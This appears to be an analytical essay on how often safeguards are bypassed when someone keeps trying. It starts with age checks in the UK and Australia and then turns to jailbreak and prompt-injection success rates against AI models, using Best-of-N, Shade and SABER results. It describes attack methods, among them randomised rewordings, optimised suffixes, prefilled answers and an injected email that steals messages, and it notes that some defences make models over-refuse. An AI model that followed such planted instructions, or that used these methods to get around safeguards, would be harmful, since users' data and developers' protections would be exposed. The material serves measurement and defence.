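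Over the same period, Pornhub's British audience fell by 13%, from 11.3 million visitors in August 2024 to 9.8 million in August 2025, according to The Independent's *UK porn site traffic plunges since age checks* (2025). This could mean that people stopped, moved to another site or began using VPNs that made them appear to be abroad. *Nearly Half of UK Porn Users Bypass Age Checks After New Law* describes a survey of British pornography users in which 45% said they had visited sites without checks and 29% said they had used a VPN to avoid them. These figures are weak evidence because they are secondhand and self-reported, but MLex's *UK age checks expand rapidly but child safety gaps persist, Ofcom says* (2026) reported that Ofcom also warned that children could still find pornography sites without checks.

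Estimates of how many children get past age checks depend heavily on what counts as a check. In an Ofcom survey reported in PocketGamer.biz's *Ofcom warns children remain exposed to online safety risks*, 5% of children said they had bypassed one, and 16% thought they could. Holyrood's *Over half of children experience harmful content online* describes research in which nearly two in five had done so. The higher figure includes tick boxes and typed birth dates, which stop only children who answer honestly.

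A quarter of those aged 11 to 17 in the Ofcom survey had used a VPN in the previous six months. That share is high, but it may not have risen, and people use VPNs for many reasons. *New data shows no rise in children's VPN use* (Freeman-Tayler, 2025) found no evidence that children had turned to VPNs to get round the new checks. If they hadn't, adults probably account for most of the surge in VPN use.

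### Australia's under-16 account rules

Since 10 December 2025, ten social media platforms, including YouTube, TikTok, Instagram and Snapchat, have had to take reasonable steps to stop Australians under 16 from holding accounts. Platforms that fail face fines, but children are not penalised. The law covers only accounts, so a child may still watch without logging in.

By the middle of that month the platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts, according to eSafety's *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026), a progress report by Australia's online safety regulator. Many children have several accounts, some of them idle, so the number of children affected must be smaller. eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) gives a better measure, from a survey of the same 803 children aged 10 to 15 before the rules began and about three months after. The share with an account on at least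 one of the platforms fell from 52.4% to 42.1%, but the share who had used one in the past four weeks fell only from 85.9% to 81.5%.

About 13% of the children had an account before the rules but not afterwards. Most of them (10% of the whole sample) kept using the platforms without their own account, and only 3% of the sample stopped.

Parents' answers were more encouraging. In a separate eSafety survey of 898 parents, the share who said their child had an account fell from 49.7% to 31.3%. The two surveys covered slightly different ages, which may explain some of the difference, but some parents probably didn't know their child had an account. Among children who used social media, the share whose parents were unaware of it rose from 23.3% to 33.3%.

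Two academic studies tried to isolate the effect of the law:

- Bursztyn, Duckworth and colleagues (2026), in *Why Bans Fail*, surveyed 507 teenagers in March and April. In the past week, 63.8% of those aged 14 and 15 had used a banned platform, compared with 87.1% of those aged 16 to 18. From this they estimated that 27% of the younger group were complying.
- Barnes, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing early effects of Australia’s Social Media Minimum Age Act*, followed 408 adolescents from before the law until three months after. More than 85% of those under 16 were still using the platforms, as the Australian website Switzer reports, and there was no meaningful gap in use between teenagers just below the age limit and those just above it.

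Bursztyn and colleagues acknowledge that the 27% may be too high, because older teenagers use social media more with or without a law. Compliance would be 21% if measured against 16-year-olds alone, 81% of whom used the platforms. Their comparison with Americans of the same age raised it to 35%. Both studies are small, and neither supports a large effect in the first few months.

Few of the children who kept their accounts had to get past any barrier. When eSafety asked them why they still had an account, half said the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age, 37.1% had an account that listed them as 16 or over, and 18.2% said the age check had got their age wrong. Only 7.4% had used a VPN. Bursztyn and colleagues give 30% for VPNs, but they asked about methods that teenagers had used or seen others use. Many children therefore kept their accounts because of gaps in the platforms'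 coverage, and counting all of them as having circumvented the rules overstates how determined they were.

Some children may also have switched to other services. The share using Pinterest, which the rules did not cover, rose from 16.6% to 21.8%, and the share using messaging services at least daily rose from 40.5% to 52.3%. eSafety cautions that the changes in platform use may be ordinary fluctuation. Most children stayed on the restricted platforms, so they had little reason to look for a replacement.

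The teenagers had a strong reason to stay on the banned platforms. Among 14- and 15-year-olds who thought all five of their closest friends still used a banned platform, 86% used one themselves, compared with 15% of those who thought none of them did. On average, teenagers said about two-thirds of their peers would have to give up the platforms before they would. Small obstacles may keep most people in China away from foreign news they hardly want, but they are much less effective at keeping teenagers off platforms they use with their friends every day.

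Some children got through by trying again. Several platforms estimate age from a picture of the user's face, a method with higher error rates for children close to 16. eSafety found that some of these platforms allowed ten or more attempts at the same check, although suppliers generally recommend no more than five. FBC News reports that one platform had allowed an average of 24 attempts a day before reversing the practice. If a 15-year-old had an independent 10% chance of passing as 16 on each attempt, the chance of passing at least once would be 41% in five attempts and 92% in 24.

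Real attempts are not independent, because the same software checks the same face each time. Some 15-year-olds will pass on the first try, and others may never pass however often they try. eSafety considers it likely that many children kept their accounts through repeated attempts, but it has no count of them. AdNews' *Most under 16s remain online, despite social media ban* (2026) reports a commercial survey by Pureprofile in which close to half of the children who had undergone a face scan passed as over 16. The survey is weak evidence and doesn't show how many tries they needed.

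The regulator, eSafety, expects platforms to limit how many times someone can attempt an age check. If a platform has reason to suspect that someone who passed a face scan is under 16, eSafety expects it to require a stronger check, such as an identity document or a bank-based check. A child who looks 17 will probably pass a second face scan as easily as the first. So far eSafety has seen little sign that the rules are wrongly shutting out people aged 16 and over, but platforms have not yet checked most children very thoroughly.

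## How often chat models give in when asked many times

A chat model's answers vary from run to run, so a request that fails on the first attempt may succeed on the fortieth. Hughes, Price and colleagues measured this in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024). After 10,000 random variations of each forbidden request, at least one had succeeded for 89% of the requests to OpenAI's GPT-4o and 78% of those to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Developers have since published success rates by number of attempts for newer models, but mostly for a different kind of attack.

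### Instructions planted in what an agent reads

An agent is a chat model that can also take actions, such as sending email or editing files. In a prompt injection attack, an outsider hides an instruction in something the agent will read. For example, a user might ask the agent to summarize an inbox where one email contains a hidden instruction to forward a month of private messages. The attacker is the outsider, not the user, and each planted text counts as one attempt, which succeeds if the agent carries out the instruction. These figures are therefore weak evidence of how often a user can obtain a forbidden answer.

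If a planted email works on 0.1% of the AI agents that read it, an outsider who gets a thousand agents to read it will succeed once on average, without trying any target twice.

Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems, collects such attacks through public competitions, then tries those that worked on several models against newer ones. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe one of these competitions in a paper with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American governments' AI testing bodies. The table shows the chance that at least one attack succeeds within a given number of attempts. The figures for Claude Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and the rest come from the system cards, or safety reports, that Anthropic published with Opus 5 in July 2026 and Fable 5.1 in September.

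| Model | Version of the test | 1 attempt | 10 | 15 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | 4.7% | 33.6% | – | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 3.1% | – | 20.0% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 0.2% | – | 2.0% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | September 2026 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | September 2026 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% | – |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% | – |

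For the newest models, attackers succeed seven to nine times as often with ten attempts as with one, close to what the simple formula predicts. At 100 attempts against Opus 4.5, the formula predicts a success rate above 99%, but the measured rate is only 63%, because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others.

Only figures from the same version of the test are comparable. The rate for Opus 5 at 15 attempts rose from 2.0% to 4.8% between July and September. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the later version had nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks, and Gray Swan ran it with Anthropic's classifiers switched on. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the newer Opus 5.5, also from September, reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every prompt injection test. Fable 5.2 followed in November.

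Anthropic warns that testing a model against a fixed collection of attacks can give a false sense of security. A harder test uses Shade, an automated attacker that Gray Swan trains on the test scenarios against earlier Claude models. Gray Swan then runs Shade against the latest models on the same scenarios, with 200 attempts per scenario. For the 40 coding scenarios, Anthropic reports the share of all attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. It also reports results with probes, which inspect what the agent reads and flag text that looks like a planted instruction.

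| Model and attacker | Successful attempts | Scenarios broken | Attempts, with probes | Scenarios, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, older Shade | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 0.39% | 11 of 40 |
| Fable 5.1, older Shade | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Opus 5, stronger Shade | 90.93% | 40 of 40 | 18.21% | 40 of 40 |
| Fable 5.1, stronger Shade | 56.87% | 38 of 40 | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |

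Against the stronger attacker, probes cut the success rate per attempt on Fable 5.1 by more than three-quarters, but they protected only two more scenarios there and none on Opus 5. At a success rate of 12.80% per attempt, an attacker needs far fewer than 200 attempts. Probes helped much more against the older attacker, because its success rates per attempt were already low enough that 200 attempts were not enough for some scenarios.

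Fable 5.1 looks worse than Opus 5 against the older attacker partly because another safeguard, meant to stop users from misusing the model, made the agent easier for outsiders to hijack. When Anthropic's cybersecurity classifier blocks a request to Fable 5.1, an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Opus 4.8 handled 95% of the requests in that test, and every successful attack went through it. Fable 5.1 itself answered 369 requests in that test and 2,826 in the test with the stronger attacker, and none of those attacks succeeded. This is encouraging, though the classifier may have diverted the most effective attacks to Opus 4.8.

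Results also vary with what the agent is doing. VentureBeat reported that when Opus 4.6 operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. Those percentages correspond to 11 and 8 scenarios out of 14, the number in Anthropic's later computer-use tests. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts on the same model succeeded. But by July, Shade was breaking 23 of 40 coding scenarios on the newer Opus 4.8, so the earlier failures may have been due as much to weak attacks as to the model's resistance.

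The later models did much better in the computer-use tests. Shade succeeded in 2 of 2,800 attempts on Fable 5.1, each in a different scenario, and in 5 of 2,800 on Opus 5, all in the same scenario, so a higher number of successful attempts does not necessarily mean that more scenarios were broken.

Anthropic calls the Shade tests deliberately permissive. Real attackers usually don't know exactly how their target is set up, and every extra attempt raises the risk of detection. These are fair reasons not to treat 38 out of 40 as a forecast, but they are less reassuring if the attacker can practise on a copy of the same product, where failures have no consequences.

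OpenAI's figures are averages per attempt. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that an automated attacker succeeded in 3.77% of attempts to plant instructions for GPT-5.6 Sol. When the attacker instead posed as a user trying to override the model's higher-priority instructions, it succeeded in about 0.05% of attempts. If every attempt had the average chance, 100 attempts would give a 98% chance of success in the first case and 5% in the second. The averages alone are not enough to tell whether every attempt had the same chance.

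### Forbidden answers from current models

Anthropic's card gives many single-attempt rates for forbidden answers but few figures that show how those rates change with repeated attempts. Without its production classifiers or a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), Fable 5.1 gave a harmful answer to 5.3% of plainly harmful requests. With the system prompt that Anthropic uses in its chat product, the rate was 0.5%. The grading was deliberately strict and counted as harmful some answers that discouraged drug use but included practical detail.

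In another test, Anthropic gave the model 61 malicious programming requests ten times each, and the model refused 90.3% of the time. Over ten attempts, the model would have complied at least once with 64% of the requests if all were equally hard, but with only about 10% if the same six succeeded every time. The results for each request could distinguish these cases, but Anthropic published only the average.

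Two tests more closely simulated a user who keeps trying. In Anthropic's test, an automated attacker had up to 400 calls to get help with a cyberattack. It could tell when the safeguards had blocked it and could return to an earlier point in the conversation to try another approach. Fable 5.1 resisted about as well as Fable 5. In Gray Swan's test, an automated attacker got useful answers to none of 100 harmful queries and two of 100 queries that could serve good or bad ends. By the rule of three, the same attacker could still succeed with as many as 3% of similar harmful queries.

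These results are far better than those for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024. But the tests used different requests, attackers and numbers of attempts, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

### When the curve levels off

Researchers can take many more measurements on small models that they run themselves. In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong (2026) address a weakness in how such models refuse requests. Refusal often depends on a single pattern of internal activity, so a jailbreak that suppresses this pattern can disable refusal altogether. The researchers find the pattern, switch it off and retrain the model to refuse without it. They repeat this with whatever pattern the retrained model relies on, for ten rounds in all, so that several independent patterns can each trigger a refusal.

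They tested the result with the Best-of-N attack on two models. For comparison, they included augmented refusal training, which teaches a model to refuse even after a harmful answer has begun, and DeepRefusal, which trains it to keep refusing while one refusal pattern is switched off. The table shows the share of requests for which the attack succeeded at least once.

| Model and defence | 1,200 attempts | 2,400 | 4,800 | 7,200 |
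|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B, no added defence | 91.4% | 96.3% | 98.0% | 98.0% |
| Augmented refusal training | 40.7% | 53.3% | 57.8% | 58.0% |
| DeepRefusal | 11.7% | 19.6% | 23.1% | 24.0% |
| Fail-closed alignment | 8.4% | 10.7% | 13.5% | 14.0% |
| Gemma2-2B, no added defence | 73.9% | 79.1% | 81.9% | 82.0% |
| Augmented refusal training | 7.8% | 9.8% | 12.0% | 12.0% |
| DeepRefusal | 1.3% | 3.2% | 6.2% | 8.0% |
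| Fail-closed alignment | 7.5% | 9.8% | 11.8% | 12.0% |

At 7,200 attempts, fail-closed alignment reduced the attack success rate from 98% to 14% on Llama2-7B and from 82% to 12% on Gemma2-2B. It was the best defence on Llama2-7B at every number of attempts tested, but on Gemma2-2B DeepRefusal looked nearly six times better at 1,200 attempts and only a third better at 7,200. The success rate of attacks against DeepRefusal grew about as fast as the number of attempts, so a test that stopped at 1,200 would have overstated its advantage.

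In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) found that the number and arrangement of attempts can also reverse which attack ranks higher. On the small model Vicuna-7B, one jailbreak method succeeded on 64% of requests and another on 32%. When the researchers limited both to five candidate answers per request, the first succeeded on 16% and the second on 66%. They had also changed how the first method searched, so the limit cannot explain the whole reversal.

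With augmented refusal training, the attack success rate against Gemma2-2B stayed at 12.0% from 4,800 attempts per request to 7,200, so the last 2,400 attempts did not succeed on any new requests. More attempts of the same kind would probably gain an attacker little for a while, and most of the remaining requests must be much harder to get past the model's refusals than those that had already succeeded.

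The remaining requests may still be breakable, even though the curve is flat over the last 2,400 attempts. Every result at 7,200 attempts is a multiple of 2%, as it would be with 50 requests, so 12% probably means that 6 succeeded and 44 did not. If each of those 44 had a 1 in 100,000 chance of succeeding on any attempt, the curve would still stay flat over that stretch about one time in three. But an attacker who sent 100,000 attempts at any one of them would have a 63% chance of success.

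Where the attack success rate levels off also depends on the model and the attack. With augmented refusal training, it levelled off at 12% on Gemma2-2B but at 58% on Llama2-7B. Without any added defence, Llama2-7B levelled off at 98%, by which point almost every request had succeeded. On the larger Gemma2-9B, a different jailbreak succeeded on 82% of requests with or without this training. When Coalson and Hong supplied the opening words of the answer, one model trained with their fail-closed alignment method still completed it harmfully more than 80% of the time.

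Some of the robustness came from refusing more requests overall, including harmless ones. Coalson and Hong also asked the models 50 harmless questions that resemble harmful ones. Gemma2-2B answered 98% of them before any added training, 88% after fail-closed alignment, 40% after augmented refusal training and 34% after DeepRefusal. The last two defences matched or beat fail-closed alignment at resisting attacks on this model, but led it to refuse about five times as many harmless questions. Latent adversarial training, which teaches a model to resist disturbances to its internal activity, held the attack success rate to 10% at 7,200 attempts. The model then answered 76% of the harmless questions, refusing twice as many as after fail-closed alignment.

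### What counts as a success

All these percentages depend on the automated judge that decides whether an answer is harmful. Nguyen and colleagues tested how much the choice of judge matters by sending Llama 2-7B 50 forbidden requests 100 times each, with no jailbreak and no change of wording. They used the default randomness setting of Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer.

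| Method of judging | Requests with at least one success in 100 attempts |
|---|---|
| Answer contains no standard refusal phrase | 100% |
| Trained classifier | 80% |
| Larger language model with written scoring rules | 50% |
| Informal check by a person | about 42% |

The phrase check counted any answer that didn't sound like a refusal as a success, including incoherent text that repeated words from the request. The stricter judge also checked whether the answer was specific and convincing. In another test, on jailbreaks that use translation, the phrase check reported a success rate of 96% and the stricter judge reported 2.7%. The researchers read 50 of one model's answers and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

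Even the lower figures are a serious result for this model. On a single attempt, none of the three automated judges counted any of the 50 requests as a success, yet repetition alone appears to have made two-fifths to half of them succeed. The human check was subjective, the researchers ran the experiment only once, and Llama 2 dates from 2023, so the figures should not be applied to current models.

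A judge's mistakes accumulate over repeated attempts just as successes do. Nguyen and colleagues show that the cumulative formula applies to these mistakes, with the judge's error rate in place of p. Assuming the mistakes are independent, the table gives the chance that the judge reports at least one false success against a filter that never fails.

| Judge's error rate | 50 attempts | 100 | 1,000 | 7,200 |
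|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 39.5% | 63.4% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 4.9% | 9.5% | 63.2% | 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 0.5% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 51.3% |
| 0.001% | 0.05% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 6.9% |

A judge that is right 99.9% of the time is accurate enough to grade single answers, but not a test with 7,200 attempts. In practice, its mistakes are not fully independent, because a judge that misreads one kind of refusal will tend to misread it again. False successes will therefore cluster on certain requests, and the total will rise more slowly than in the table.

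The same arithmetic gives some support to Coalson and Hong's low figures. If their judge had made independent mistakes on more than about 2 in 100,000 failed attempts, those mistakes alone would have produced a success rate above 12% at 7,200 attempts. So either the judge was very accurate on these refusals or its mistakes were concentrated on a few requests. This reasoning can't check the high rates for the undefended models, because a judge may err more often on one model's answers than on another's.

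Missed successes distort the results less. If a judge overlooks half of the real successes, the attacker appears to need twice as many attempts, but a request that succeeds repeatedly will still eventually count as broken. When many attempts are allowed, judging errors therefore mostly raise the reported success rate. They can raise it further when an automated attacker uses the judge's scores to choose its next attempt, because the search may find answers that the judge scores highly but that aren't useful. In Nguyen and colleagues' comparison of jailbreaks, the same language model guided some of the attacks and graded the results.

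Developers can avoid much of this problem when success is an action, because a program can check whether an action happened more easily than whether a forbidden answer about chemistry would work. In Anthropic's tests of agents that browse the web, a program checks whether the planted instruction took effect. With its full safeguards on, Fable 5.1 resisted all ten attempts in each of 110 scenarios. There is little doubt that every attempt failed, but by the rule of three, attacks could still succeed within ten attempts in up to 2.7% of similar scenarios.

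## Why success climbs more slowly than the simple formula says

A user who repeats one request with a fixed chance of success should get through quickly. If that chance is 10%, every 22 attempts cut the remaining chance of failure by about 90%, a pattern called exponential decay. But when Hughes and colleagues ran their Best-of-N attack on a set of requests, the share that had never succeeded shrank much more slowly. It roughly followed a power law, in which the attacker has to multiply the number of attempts, rather than add a fixed number, to cut the remaining failures by a given proportion.

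Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, showed how both patterns can be true. They replotted the earlier Best-of-N results separately for each of 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set. Each request followed exponential decay, as the formula predicts. The power law appeared only in the average, because some requests were far harder than others.

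### Unequal difficulty

Suppose a test set has equal numbers of three kinds of request, with per-attempt success rates of 10%, 1% and 0.1%. The average is 3.7%. The table compares this mixed set with one in which every request has that average rate.

| Attempts | Requests at 10% | At 1% | At 0.1% | Whole mixed set | Every request at 3.7% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65% | 10% | 1% | 25% | 31% |
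| 100 | over 99.9% | 63% | 10% | 58% | 98% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 63% | 88% | over 99.9% |

The easy requests account for most of the average p, but they succeed early and add no further successes after that. After 1,000 attempts, nearly all the requests that still haven't succeeded have a p of 0.1%. For the same average p, requests that vary in difficulty always have a lower cumulative success rate after two or more attempts than requests that are equally difficult, because lowering one request's p adds more failures than raising another's by the same amount removes.

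With only three kinds of request, the decay becomes exponential again once only the hardest kind remains. A power law requires a range of increasingly hard requests. After N attempts, the requests still failing are mostly those with a p below about 1/N. If the share of requests with a p below some small value x is proportional to x^b, for a positive number b, then the share still failing is roughly proportional to (1/N)^b, or N^(−b), which is a power law.

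For small p, (1 − p)^N is very close to e^(−Np). If the share of requests with difficulty below x is proportional to x^b, the density of requests at difficulty p is proportional to p^(b−1). The average chance of failure is then proportional to the integral of p^(b−1)·e^(−Np). Substituting u = Np takes a factor of N^(−b) outside the integral and leaves a constant, so the average follows a power law in N. Schaeffer and colleagues also proved the converse, that under mild conditions the average follows a power law only if the distribution of difficulty has this shape near zero.

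The fitted exponents for jailbreaks ranged from 0.26 for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to 0.49 for OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. Once most requests have succeeded, halving the remaining failures takes about four times as many attempts at an exponent of 0.49 and about fifteen times as many at 0.26. Meta's Llama 3 8B was an exception, with a success rate that climbed faster than any power law. The attack succeeded on every request within the 10,000 attempts allowed, so there were no very hard requests to slow the average down.

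The power law therefore depends on both the model and the choice of requests. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that it turns up so often partly because researchers deliberately build test sets that vary in difficulty, and partly because a striking pattern attracts more attention than a messy one. Their jailbreak data also had a small flaw, because Hughes and colleagues had made attempts in batches of 60 and stopped after the first success, so the attempts were not strictly independent.

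### The SABER model

Feng and colleagues turned this explanation into a prediction method called SABER (scaling-aware best-of-N estimation of risk), which works in four steps.

1. Each request has its own p, which they treat as a random draw from a Beta(α, β) distribution. This is a flexible family of curves on the range from 0 to 1, with a density proportional to p^(α−1)·(1 − p)^(β−1). Both α and β are positive numbers. A smaller α puts more requests close to zero, and a larger β makes easy requests rarer. The average p is α/(α + β).
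2. Attempts at the same request are independent, so all N of them fail with probability (1 − p)^N.
3. Averaging that probability over the Beta distribution gives the share of requests that have not succeeded after N attempts: [Γ(α+β)/Γ(β)] · [Γ(β+N)/Γ(α+β+N)]. Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that are not whole. For a whole number m, Γ(m) = (m − 1)!.
4. When N is large, the second bracket is close to N^(−α), so the success rate after N attempts is about 1 − [Γ(α+β)/Γ(β)]·N^(−α).

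The exponent of the power law is thus α, and β affects only the constant in front. In one simulation, Feng and colleagues set α = 0.4 and β = 4, which gives an average p of 0.4/4.4, or 9.1%, and a constant Γ(4.4)/Γ(4) of about 1.69. The table uses the exact expression for 1 and 10 attempts, where the approximation is poor.

| Attempts | Success rate with α = 0.4, β = 4 | If every request had a p of 9.1% |
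|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 10 | 41% | 61% |
| 100 | 73% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 89% | over 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 96% | over 99.9% |

An attacker needs 2^(1/0.4), or about 5.7, times as many attempts to halve the remaining failures. Reaching 95% success takes roughly 6,600 attempts per request, and reaching 99% takes about 370,000. If all requests were equally hard, 32 attempts would be enough for 95% and 49 for 99%.

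Each failure is evidence that the request is a hard one, which is another way to explain the slowdown. In the Beta model, the chance that the next attempt succeeds after n failures in a row is α/(α + β + n). It starts at 9.1%, then drops to 0.38% after 100 failures and 0.04% after 1,000. The chance falls because the easy requests have already succeeded, leaving the hard ones, even though the filter is no stronger than before.

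All this assumes that the user wants one particular answer. Feng and colleagues also consider attempts that each target a randomly chosen harmful request. Each attempt then has the average chance of success, so the simple formula applies again, and in this example 32 attempts give a 95% chance of at least one success. Unequal difficulty therefore offers little protection against someone who will accept any forbidden answer.

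### Predicting 1,000 attempts from 100

To use SABER, testers make a modest number of attempts at each request, count the successes, and find the α and β that make those counts most likely. In the version that worked best, they then start from the measured success rate and use α only to extend the curve. If 73% of requests have succeeded after 100 attempts and α is 0.4, the prediction for 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.27 × (100/1,000)^0.4, or about 89%.

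Feng and colleagues tested this on the same 159 HarmBench requests, using three kinds of jailbreak, two models (GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 3.1 8B) and two automated judges. They used 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate at 1,000 attempts. SABER's average error across the twelve combinations was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a baseline that put each request's observed success rate into the simple formula. The paper's introduction gives SABER's error as 1.25 points, but the abstract gives 1.66, which matches the average of the detailed results.

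The baseline did badly because it treats a request with no successes in 100 attempts as impossible. When the attack randomly changed letters in requests to GPT-4.1 mini, 88.6% of requests had succeeded by 1,000 attempts, by one judge's scoring. The baseline had predicted 67.0% and SABER 82.5%. This was SABER's largest error, and it should worry developers because it underestimated the risk. Feng and colleagues found that SABER tends to underestimate attackers more than it overestimates them.

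The ranking of attacks can also change with the number of attempts. On GPT-4.1 mini, random letter changes did worse at one attempt than ADV-LLM, a model trained to write text that weakens refusals, but had overtaken it by 15. The fitted values explain why. The average p was about 27% for ADV-LLM and 15% for the letter changes, but α was 0.16 for ADV-LLM and 0.37 for the letter changes. ADV-LLM did very well on some requests and almost nothing on many others, so halving its remaining failures would take about 76 times as many attempts, compared with 6.5 times for the letter changes. By 1,000 attempts ADV-LLM had succeeded on 75% of requests and the letter changes on 93%. (In one passage Feng and colleagues write that a small α means rapid growth, but their formula and these results show the opposite.)

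Before SABER, researchers mostly predicted success over many attempts by plotting success rates on logarithmic scales and extending a straight line. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) explain why this often goes wrong in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*. The points on the line all come from the same sample of answers, so they are not independent, and at small numbers of attempts the curve may not yet have settled into its eventual slope. They also fit a Beta distribution, but recommend using new attempts on the hardest requests, each time choosing the one tried least so far, because whether an easy request has a p of 25% or 75% makes almost no difference to the curve after 100 attempts.

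More fundamentally, the exponent may not be constant. In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) attacked small open models by adding random noise to the numerical form of each request, making up to 10,000 noisy versions of 400 requests. The exponent rose from about 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 between 100 and 1,000 attempts, with no sign of levelling off. Biroli explains this by proposing that difficulty follows a roughly log-normal distribution, which has fewer extremely hard requests than a Beta distribution.

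Biroli fitted a log-normal and a Beta distribution to the same data, 100 noisy versions of each request with 300 answers to each, and used them to predict the share of requests still failing after up to 10,000 attempts. The log-normal prediction was typically off by a factor of about 1.2, while the Beta prediction was off by 1.7 on one model and nearly 2 on the other. If the exponent does rise, a method that holds it constant will eventually underestimate attackers' success, and SABER also tends to err in that direction.

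But Biroli's main judge was very lenient. When a person checked a sample of the answers it had marked as jailbreaks on one model, only 14% were harmful. The log-normal prediction held up about as well with a stricter judge. Neither Biroli nor Feng and colleagues tested the strongest commercial models. SABER is good evidence for a tenfold extrapolation on the kinds of model and attack it has covered. Much longer extrapolations depend on the shape of the distribution very close to zero, where researchers have the least data.

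### Requests that may never succeed

SABER assumes that everyone gets through in the end, so it cannot support that conclusion, which people often draw from such curves. Under its Beta distribution, no request has a p of exactly zero, so the predicted success rate has to approach 100% as attempts increase. Kazdan and colleagues make the same assumption explicitly.

Feng and colleagues describe a simple alternative in which a share π of requests have a p of zero, perhaps because a safety filter always blocks the answer, and the rest follow the Beta distribution. The success rate then levels off at 1 − π. If π is 5% and the other requests follow the earlier example, the success rate is 85% after 1,000 attempts and 91% after 10,000, and it never exceeds 95%.

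The data contain hints of such requests. The Beta distribution fitted adequately in nine of the twelve combinations, and Feng and colleagues attribute the weaker fits partly to unusually many requests that succeeded almost always or almost never. Under stricter judging, up to 43 of Biroli's 400 requests never succeeded. Some of the measured curves in the previous section also levelled off.

None of this proves that any p is zero, because a request with a very small p can also fail thousands of times in a row. The overall curve is weak evidence too. In a test with 159 requests, the example with α = 0.4 and β = 4 would leave about 17 still failing after 1,000 attempts and 7 after 10,000. If three of the 159 had p = 0, the numbers would be about 20 and 10, and chance alone could easily produce a difference of three.

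More attempts can lower the upper limit on p, but never to zero. This may not matter much to a developer. If p is one in a billion, even a user who makes a million attempts has only a 0.1% chance of success, so the request is practically impossible. The claim that everyone gets through eventually is true if p is above zero and the user can keep trying indefinitely, but it doesn't help much in predicting what a user with limited time will achieve.

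### Attackers who improve

A request has no single success probability p, because the chance of success also depends on how the attacker words it. The models so far assume that the attacker's method stays the same across attempts. Kazdan and colleagues explicitly exclude attackers who use earlier results to change their approach, though people often do this after a refusal.

Even slow learning makes a large difference. If p starts at 0.1% but the user learns enough from each failure to raise it by 0.1 percentage points, 76 attempts give a 95% chance of success, instead of the 2,995 needed at a constant 0.1%. The chance that all attempts fail then shrinks faster than exponentially, because each attempt is more likely to succeed than the one before.

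In *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026) measured the effect of an attack that raises p across a whole set of requests. They repeatedly sampled answers to plain requests, then to the same requests with added text that an automated search had optimised to weaken refusals. Without the added text, the remaining failures declined slowly, following a power law. With it, they declined exponentially on weaker models such as Llama 3.2 3B.

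In their formula, the share of requests still failing after k attempts is proportional to k^(−ν)·e^(−μk). The first factor is the power law, and the second depends on the hardest request, which has a p of 1 − e^(−μ). If some requests have a p arbitrarily close to zero, μ is zero and only the power law remains. But if the attack gives even the hardest request a p of 1%, at most 0.004% of requests still fail after 1,000 attempts, compared with 11% in the SABER example.

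The power law persisted under attack on a stronger model, GPT-Turbo-4.5, so the change is not inevitable. The search for the added text also took place before sampling began, so the experiment shows the effect of a better attack and is only indirect evidence about users who learn from each refusal.

Biroli suspects that the exponential decline comes from the size of the test set. In any finite set of requests that can all succeed, one is the hardest. Once nearly all the remaining failures come from that request, the failure rate falls exponentially whatever the attack. When Biroli compared smaller and larger subsets of requests, the exponential phase began later in the larger ones, as expected if the test set is the cause. This is convincing for the random-noise attack in Biroli's experiments. But the theory does not cover attacks that search for better wording, so it is still unclear whether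 Halder and colleagues found a real change on weaker models. Repeating their experiment with many more requests would help to settle this.

Attackers who adapt their prompts can also run into diminishing returns. Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran (2026), in *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models*, compared four types of attack by the computing power each used, including one that refines its own prompts. Success was well described by a curve that climbs steeply and then flattens out. Success also depends on the attacker's ability. In *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming*, which covers more than 500 pairings of an attacking model with a target, more capable models were better attackers, and success dropped sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. A user with a weak assistant may therefore learn little from a strong model's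 refusals, even after many attempts.

### Forecasting the first failure

A developer about to release a model faces a different problem from a user who wants one particular answer. If a single harmful answer to anybody would be serious, the easiest query anyone will send matters most, not the hardest. A test with a thousand queries may well miss that query if users will send millions.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate this risk from small tests. They measure p for each test query, even when it is tiny, and study how the largest p grows as they add queries. Based on the statistics of extreme events, they expect −ln(−ln p) for the most dangerous query to rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries. They fit a line to the ten highest values in the test and extend it to larger numbers of queries.

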